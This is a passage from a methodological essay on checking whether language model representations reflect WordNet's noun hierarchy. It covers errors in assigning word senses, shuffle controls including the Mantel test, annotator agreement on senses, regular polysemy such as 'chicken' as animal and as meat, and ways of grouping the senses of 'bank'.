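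Overlapping word groups are a better explanation for the nonsense results. As in the earlier example of mammals and animals, random vectors are enough to produce a right angle if the overall category contains all the words in the smaller ones. (A commenter suspected that Park's rescaling of the space was responsible. The angles do disappear without it, but random parents do not give right angles even with it.)

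If any nested groups of words can satisfy a measure, we can't use it to distinguish a good sense rule from a bad one. A rule that assigns "bank" to the riverside sense adds the word to the groups for "slope" and "geological formation", while a rule that assigns it to the financial sense adds it to the groups for "institution" and "organization". The groups are nested in both cases, so the right angles remain.

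Park's control with separate 70% samples breaks this nesting. For random vectors with 50 mammal words among 200 animal words, averaging the sampled words should give a cosine of about −0.16 instead of 0. The real vectors passed this control, so the groups reflect meaning, but some words may still be in the wrong group.

In fact, many wrong senses can leave a right angle unchanged. Suppose that correctly placed animal words average to a vector a, and correctly placed mammal words average to a + m, where m is at right angles to a. Now add wrongly placed words whose vectors average to zero. If they make up a share e of the animal group and a share f of the mammal group, the two averages become:

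- **Animal:** (1 − e)a
- **Mammal:** (1 − f)(a + m)

The dot product between the animal vector and the difference, mammal minus animal, is:

(1 − e)(e − f)||a||²

This is zero whenever e equals f. If 30% of the words in each group are wrong, the angle is still exactly 90 degrees. The angle changes only if one group has a larger share of errors. With 10% wrong among animals, 30% wrong among mammals, and a and m of equal length, the cosine is −0.27.

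The membership scores in the same study would be more useful for checking senses. A word should score close to 0, not 1, for a group it doesn't belong to, so a researcher could leave a word out of training and compare its scores for the groups that match its different senses.

### Shuffling synsets across words

Shuffling can show whether a result depends on the sense rule, but the researcher has to choose carefully what to shuffle.

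The most common control gives every word the synset of another randomly chosen word. This keeps the vectors and the overall distribution of tree distances but breaks all links between them. Park and colleagues used a version of this control, shuffling the unembedding vectors among the words. If the real correlation is no higher than the shuffled ones, the study has found no evidence of the hierarchy.

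This control does little to detect wrong senses. In the earlier example of random errors, a sense rule that was right for only 70% of words reduced a correlation of 0.50 to 0.25. Shuffled synsets would give a correlation of about 0, so a study with a correlation of 0.25 would still pass easily despite its errors.

The shuffle must also move whole words, not individual pairs. A list of 1,000 words has 499,500 pairs, and if they were independent, the correlation would typically vary by only about 0.0014 by chance. But pairs that share a word are not independent, because a word deep in the hierarchy tends to be far from all the others. If such differences between words accounted for half of the variation in both the model's distances and the tree distances, the correlation would vary by about 0.016 by chance, 11 times as much. A correlation of 0.02 would then be unremarkable, although it would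 look overwhelming if the pairs were treated as independent.

Statisticians use the Mantel test to deal with this dependence:

1. Put the model's distances in one table and the tree distances in another, with a row and a column for every word.
2. Compute the correlation between the tables.
3. Put the words of one table in a random order, moving each word's row and column together.
4. Compute the correlation again, and repeat the shuffle m times.
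5. Count the number k of shuffled correlations that are at least as high as the real one.

The p-value, the probability of a result at least this high if the two tables were unrelated, is:

p = (k + 1) / (m + 1)

The number of shuffles limits how small p can be. The study by He and colleagues used 20 for each category, so its smallest possible p was 1/21, or about 0.048. With 999 shuffles, it would be 0.001. If a study has several points for one lemma, such as variants or occurrences in different sentences, the shuffle should move them together. If the study trains a probe, the researcher has to retrain it after each shuffle.

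### Shuffling only among a word's own senses

A more specific control keeps each word and changes only its sense. For vectors without context, the researcher assigns each word one of its own synsets at random and compares the result with the result from the sense rule.

Suppose every word has two senses, the true correlation is 0.50 and errors are random. Choosing senses at random, as the control does, is right for half of the words and gives a correlation of about 0.13. A rule that is right for 80% of the words gives 0.32, so comparing it with the control shows that the rule helps. If half of the words have only one sense, the correlations rise to 0.28 and 0.41, and the difference shrinks. The control is therefore most informative for pairs that include at least one ambiguous word.

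If the rule does no better than a random choice, it may be choosing badly, but the senses may also be close together in WordNet, or the vectors may blend them so evenly that no single sense fits. The control also cannot validate a rule that chooses senses from the model's own distances, because such a rule selects the senses that fit and so will usually beat a random choice.

With tagged sentences, the researcher can shuffle the tags among occurrences of the same lemma. For "bank", the 25 riverside tags and 20 financial tags would be distributed at random over the 45 sentences. The word form, the sentences and the number of examples of each sense stay the same. A probe that only recognises "bank" should therefore score equally well with the real and the shuffled tags. If it does better with the real ones, it must be using information that differs between the sentences.

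This is the most direct check for a probe that recognises words instead of senses, but it has two limits:

- **Many tags stay right by chance.** For "bank", about 51% of the shuffled tags still match the original sense. For a word with one sense in 90% of its uses, about 82% do, so the shuffle barely changes the data. Results for words with more balanced senses are more informative.
- **Topic can produce the same difference.** A sentence about a mortgage resembles other sentences about finance. The probe could use this resemblance even if the activation for "bank" did not represent the sense of the word itself.

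A researcher can also add errors deliberately to see how strongly a measure responds to them. Replacing the senses of 10% of the words in a list at random should reduce the correlation to about 81% of its previous value, and replacing 20% should reduce it to about 64%. Errors between nearby senses would have less effect. A measure that hardly changes, which might be true of the right angles, cannot be used to compare sense rules. This test cannot show how many errors the data already contained, because random errors reduce the correlation by the same proportion whatever its starting value. That still requires people to check a sample of the senses.

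## Are WordNet's sense distinctions the right ones for this comparison?

Even when a word has the correct sense label, its distance from other words in WordNet can be misleading, because WordNet separates some meanings that people struggle to tell apart and puts some closely related meanings in distant branches of the hierarchy.

### How often do people agree on a sense?

When two people tag the same text with WordNet senses, they often choose different ones. *SemEval-2007 Task 07* (Navigli, Litkowski and Hargraves, 2007) cites agreement of 72.5% and 67.3% from two earlier tagging projects. Annotators agree more often on nouns than on verbs. *Number or Nuance* (Brown, Rood and Palmer) cites a project with 86% agreement on nouns and 72% on verbs.

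Even 86% agreement is low for comparing distances. If the disagreements were random, the two annotators' tags would give the same tree distance for only about 74% of noun pairs (0.86 × 0.86). The correlation between the two annotators' distances would then be about 0.74, even before comparing either set with a model.

Navigli and colleagues reduced the disagreement by merging senses. They matched each WordNet sense to one of the word's main numbered entries in the Oxford Dictionary of English, then grouped the senses that matched the same entry. This cut the average number of choices per word from 6.18 to 3.06. Two annotators agreed on 93.8% of a sample of 710 words. WordNet's first sense was in the right group for 77% of nouns, so merging also makes the first-sense rule more accurate.

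Annotators seem to disagree about WordNet senses because the differences in meaning are small, rather than because the lists are long. In a study of 40 verbs by Brown and colleagues, annotators agreed 56% of the time when using WordNet's senses and 91% when using those of OntoNotes, a project that merges WordNet senses by hand. For example, WordNet has eight senses for the verb "control", while OntoNotes has two. To test whether shorter lists explained the higher agreement, the researchers gave other annotators only the WordNet senses from a single OntoNotes group. This cut the average number of choices from 14.6 to 5.6, but agreement did not improve.

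OntoNotes reaches 91% partly because its editors revise a group of senses if annotators agree less than 90% of the time in a trial. Passonneau, Salleb-Aoussi and colleagues also found, in *Word Sense Annotation of Polysemous Words by Multiple Annotators*, that agreement on WordNet senses varied widely between words, even though the annotators had the same training, and did not depend on how many senses a word had.

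Experts have similar difficulties. When three lexicographers reviewed disputed labels for Philippov and colleagues, their agreement on WordNet senses was 0.537, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The disputed labels were unusually hard cases, so the figure does not apply to ordinary text. Coarser senses improved both the lexicographers' agreement and the models' accuracy in all four sets of senses tested. One of those sets came from Glite, the company where most of the researchers work.

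### Related senses in distant branches

Disagreements would do little harm to a taxonomic correlation if the senses people confuse were close together in WordNet. Peters and Kilgarriff (2000) tested whether such senses are close in *Discovering Semantic Regularity in Lexical Resources*, using a lexicographer's matching of 41 words between WordNet 1.5 and another dictionary. They counted two WordNet senses as closely related if both matched the same sense in the other dictionary.

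Only one of the nine closely related pairs of nouns shared a direct hypernym. Five had no common hypernym according to the text, although six are labelled remote in the accompanying table. The remote pairs include "onion" as a plant and as a food, and "bet" as the money risked and as the act of betting. Such pairs do meet in WordNet 3.0, which has a single root for nouns that WordNet 1.5 lacked, but often only near the top. Nine pairs are a small sample, but they show that closely related senses need not be close in the hierarchy.

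Many of these pairs follow a pattern called regular polysemy, in which several words have the same two kinds of meaning. For example, "chicken" and "lamb" can each mean an animal or its meat. Peters and Kilgarriff searched WordNet for pairs of branches that shared at least three words, then checked about 100 of these branch pairs by hand. The table shows some of the patterns they found.

| Pattern | Examples | Words found |
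|---|---|---|
| Container and quantity | barrel, kettle | 33 |
| Music and dance | waltz, bolero | 20 |
| Composition and group of singers | trio, quartet | 16 |
| Building and institution | school, court | 15 |

WordNet 3.0 classifies chicken the animal as a living thing and chicken the meat as a food. Their paths to the root meet only at physical entity, one link below it, so they are more than a dozen links apart. In the paths that Jurafsky and Martin print for "bass", the singer and the instrument are 13 links apart, although both senses refer to the lowest musical range. The unrelated riverside and financial senses of "bank" are closer together than that.

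Dictionaries also record these patterns inconsistently. Peters and Kilgarriff note that dictionaries list a food sense for "turkey" but not for "ostrich", because people seldom talk about eating ostrich. A study that keeps only words with a single sense could therefore remove "turkey" and keep "ostrich", although English speakers can use both words for meat.

The order of senses is also a problem for bare words. WordNet 3.0 lists the meat first for "chicken" but the animal first for "lamb". The first-sense rule therefore puts the two words in distant branches, even though each has an animal sense and a meat sense.

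### What happens when a model keeps related senses together?

Suppose that a model places the company and building senses of "bank" close together. The building's direct hypernym in WordNet is "depository", a place for storing things. As a simple example, put four points on a line, with "institution" at 0, the company at 4, the building at 5 and "depository" at 9. The distances are then:

| Pair | Tree distance | Model distance |
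|---|---|---|
| Bank (building) and depository | 1 | 4 |
| Bank (company) and institution | 2 | 4 |
| Institution and depository | 11 | 9 |
| Bank (building) and institution | 12 | 5 |
| Bank (company) and depository | 13 | 5 |
| Bank (company) and bank (building) | 14 | 1 |

This model's distances are sensible. The company is closer to "institution" than the building is, and the building is closer to "depository". Every sense label is correct, but the Spearman correlation is −0.09 because the pair furthest apart in WordNet is the closest pair in the model. Without that pair, the correlation is 0.63.

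One such pair hardly matters in a long list, but regular polysemy affects many pairs at once. Suppose a list contains 50 words that each name both an animal and its meat, with one point for each sense. The 100 points form 4,950 pairs. Only 50 of these pair two senses of the same word, but another 2,450 pair an animal with the meat of a different animal. If the model places chicken meat close to chickens and chickens close to lambs, it must also place chicken meat fairly close to lambs, whereas WordNet puts them far apart. A study might leave out pairs with the same lemma to limit the influence of word form, but this would remove only the 50 same-word pairs and keep the other 2,450.

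The corrected mean for blended vectors also assumes that a word's senses are as far apart in the model as in WordNet, which may not hold for related senses. If "bank" meant the company half the time and the building the other half, the formula would subtract 3.5 from its distance to every unambiguous word. But if the model places the two senses at almost the same point, the right correction is close to zero.

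### Grouping the senses of "bank"

Researchers can group WordNet's senses so that a study does not depend on distinctions people cannot make reliably. The table compares two ways of grouping the noun senses of "bank".

The homonym groups follow Dictionary.com, which divides "bank" into three entries by origin. The supersenses are WordNet's 26 broad noun categories, and HyperDic shows the category of each sense.

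| WordNet sense of "bank" | Homonym group | Supersense |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Riverside | Slope | Object |
| 2. Financial institution | Money | Group |
| 3. Ridge | Slope | Object |
| 4. Row of similar objects | Row | Group |
| 5. Reserve | Money | Possession |
| 6. Gambling funds | Money | Possession |
| 7. Sloping road | Slope | Object |
| 8. Money box | Money | Artifact |
| 9. Bank building | Money | Artifact |
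| 10. Aircraft manoeuvre | Slope | Act |

**Homonym groups** put the company and building senses of "bank" together and separate both from the riverside sense. Hall Maudslay and Teufel's automatic annotation makes this grouping possible for all of WordNet. People also find homonyms easier to distinguish than detailed senses. When two annotators matched WordNet senses to the Oxford English Dictionary, they chose the same main entry 97.6% of the time but the same detailed sense only 80.4% of the time.

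The method deliberately undercounts homonyms by treating senses as related when their origins are unclear. It found 297 homonymous word forms, including "bank", or about 1.5% of the ambiguous words that appear in both dictionaries. Treating every separate Oxford entry as a homonym raises the share to 4.8%, so for at least 95% of these words, all the senses of a given part of speech end up in one group. The boundary between homonyms and related senses is also not always clear. For example, Dictionary.com traces both the money and row meanings of "bank" to a word for a bench.

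**Supersenses** group the senses of "bank" less intuitively, putting the financial institution in the same category as a row of switches and separating it from its building. They also separate chicken the animal from chicken the food. Supersenses suit tests of whether a model distinguishes broad categories, such as the one on Pythia-160M, but they do not group senses related by regular polysemy.

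**Merging along hypernym links** reduces the number of labels without merging the senses of any one word. Vial, Lecouteux and Schwab (2019), in *Sense Vocabulary Compression through the Semantic Knowledge of WordNet*, developed the method to help disambiguation programs learn from small amounts of tagged text:

1. Take every pair of senses of the same word and find the first hypernym they share.
2. Mark the two synsets directly below that hypernym, one on each path, as necessary.
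3. Replace every sense in WordNet with the first necessary synset on its path to the root, starting with the sense itself.

A program can separate the animal and computer senses of "mouse" using only broad labels such as "living thing" and "artifact". But "prey" can be an animal or a person, so the program also needs separate labels for those. Grouping senses under the broadest labels that still separate each word's senses reduces 206,941 word senses to 39,147 groups, with almost no change in disambiguation accuracy.

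This does not help with "bank", because the method always keeps two senses of one lemma in different groups. The riverside and sloping road senses share the direct hypernym "slope", so the method marks both as necessary. It merges different words instead, which can give each group more tagged examples, but a study can no longer measure the distance between two words in the same group.

### Merged senses still need a distance

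A group of senses can have several positions in WordNet, so researchers who merge senses also have to decide how to measure distance. Suppose they merge the company and building senses of "bank" into a single node and keep all their links. The merged node is two links from "institution" and one from "depository", so the path between those two is now three links long instead of 11. Merging the senses of "school" and "court" would create similar shortcuts, making organisations and buildings in general look closely related.

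The study could instead leave the hierarchy unchanged and measure the distance to the closest sense in each group, but like the closest-sense rule, this can produce distances that no three points in space can have.

Another option is to give each group the position of its most common sense. "Bank" would then have three positions: the riverside, the financial institution and the row. This leaves the hierarchy intact and does not require the model to separate the company from its building. But it puts the building in the wrong branch, so a model would score worse for placing bank buildings near other buildings.

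Homonym groups may therefore be more useful as a check on WordNet's senses than as a replacement for them. With sense-tagged text, a researcher could relabel some occurrences of "bank" from company to building, and in a separate test from company to riverside. If only the change to riverside lowers the correlation, the model probably does not separate the company and building senses as WordNet does. Both tests should relabel the same number of occurrences, and the researcher should account for how much each change alters the tree distances.

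### Is the model or WordNet at fault?

Some disagreements between a model and WordNet may reflect faults in WordNet. Whether a study should account for this depends on what it is meant to measure.

One position is that WordNet is the standard and a model should be scored against it. Its hierarchy represents a specific relation, "is a kind of", and a bank building is not a kind of organisation, nor is chicken meat a kind of animal. A model that places these pairs of senses close together may be representing a real connection, but not a taxonomic one. A fixed standard also lets researchers compare models fairly. If they could revise the hierarchy whenever it didn't match a model's activations, no result could count against the model.

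The opposing position is that WordNet is a product of editorial decisions, some of which are poor. McCrae, Rudnicka and Bond, who started an open successor, cite criticism that WordNet contains many errors and that its senses are sometimes too fine or too coarse. For example, WordNet 1.5 has one sense of "sanction" for formal approval, classified as communication, and another for authorisation, classified as an act. Peters and Kilgarriff could not tell what distinction the editors had intended. It seems unreasonable to penalise a model for placing these two senses close together.

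The case against WordNet is strongest for senses like these, which people cannot reliably distinguish. It is weaker for chicken the animal and chicken the meat, which people can easily tell apart. In that case the hierarchy may put the senses in the right categories even though its distances measure similarity poorly. Models do not always make coarser distinctions, either. *WiC is Not WSD* reports that they tend to make finer distinctions than the test's labels do when judging whether two uses of a word have the same meaning.

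### What evidence could settle a disagreement?

Researchers can use human ratings of words in context to check whether a model's distances match people's sense of similarity. For *Patterns of Lexical Ambiguity in Contextualised Language Models*, people read two short sentences containing the same word, such as "chicken", "newspaper" or "school", and rated how similar its meanings were. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average rating was 0.89 for the same sense, 0.73 for related senses and 0.17 for homonyms. *RAW-C* (2021) found the same order with a different set of words.

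People therefore rate related senses as much more like the same sense than like homonyms. Tree distance does not reflect this, as the senses of "bank" showed. The ratings correlated at 0.69 with similarities between BERT Large's activations, so a model's activations can differ from WordNet on related senses and still largely match people's ratings.

But the raters judged similarity, not category membership. A researcher would also need to ask people whether, for example, the chicken in a soup is a kind of animal. If people say no but still rate the two meanings as similar, WordNet's categories are right, and the closeness of the two meanings in the model's activations reflects similarity rather than category membership. If people cannot agree on the category, that pair of senses is a poor test of the model. If the activations match neither the similarity ratings nor the category judgements,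 the error is more likely to be in the model.

A model might also place the two senses of "chicken" close together only because they share a spelling. Ait Hou and Hwa examined features that another program extracted from GPT-2's activations, and found that 18–32% of the active ones did not distinguish between senses of the same word. English has different words for some animals and their meat, and these can serve as a control. If a model places "pork" about as close to "pig" as it places the meat sense of "chicken" to the animal sense, shared spelling cannot explain most of the closeness between the two senses.

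Corrections to WordNet could also help show whether a mismatch comes from WordNet or from the model. A researcher could correlate the model's distances with those in the original hierarchy, then with those in a later edition whose editors had not consulted the model. If the correlation is higher with the later edition, at least part of the original mismatch came from WordNet. A researcher who merges senses should likewise choose the groups before looking at the model's distances, so that the model doesn't influence the choice.
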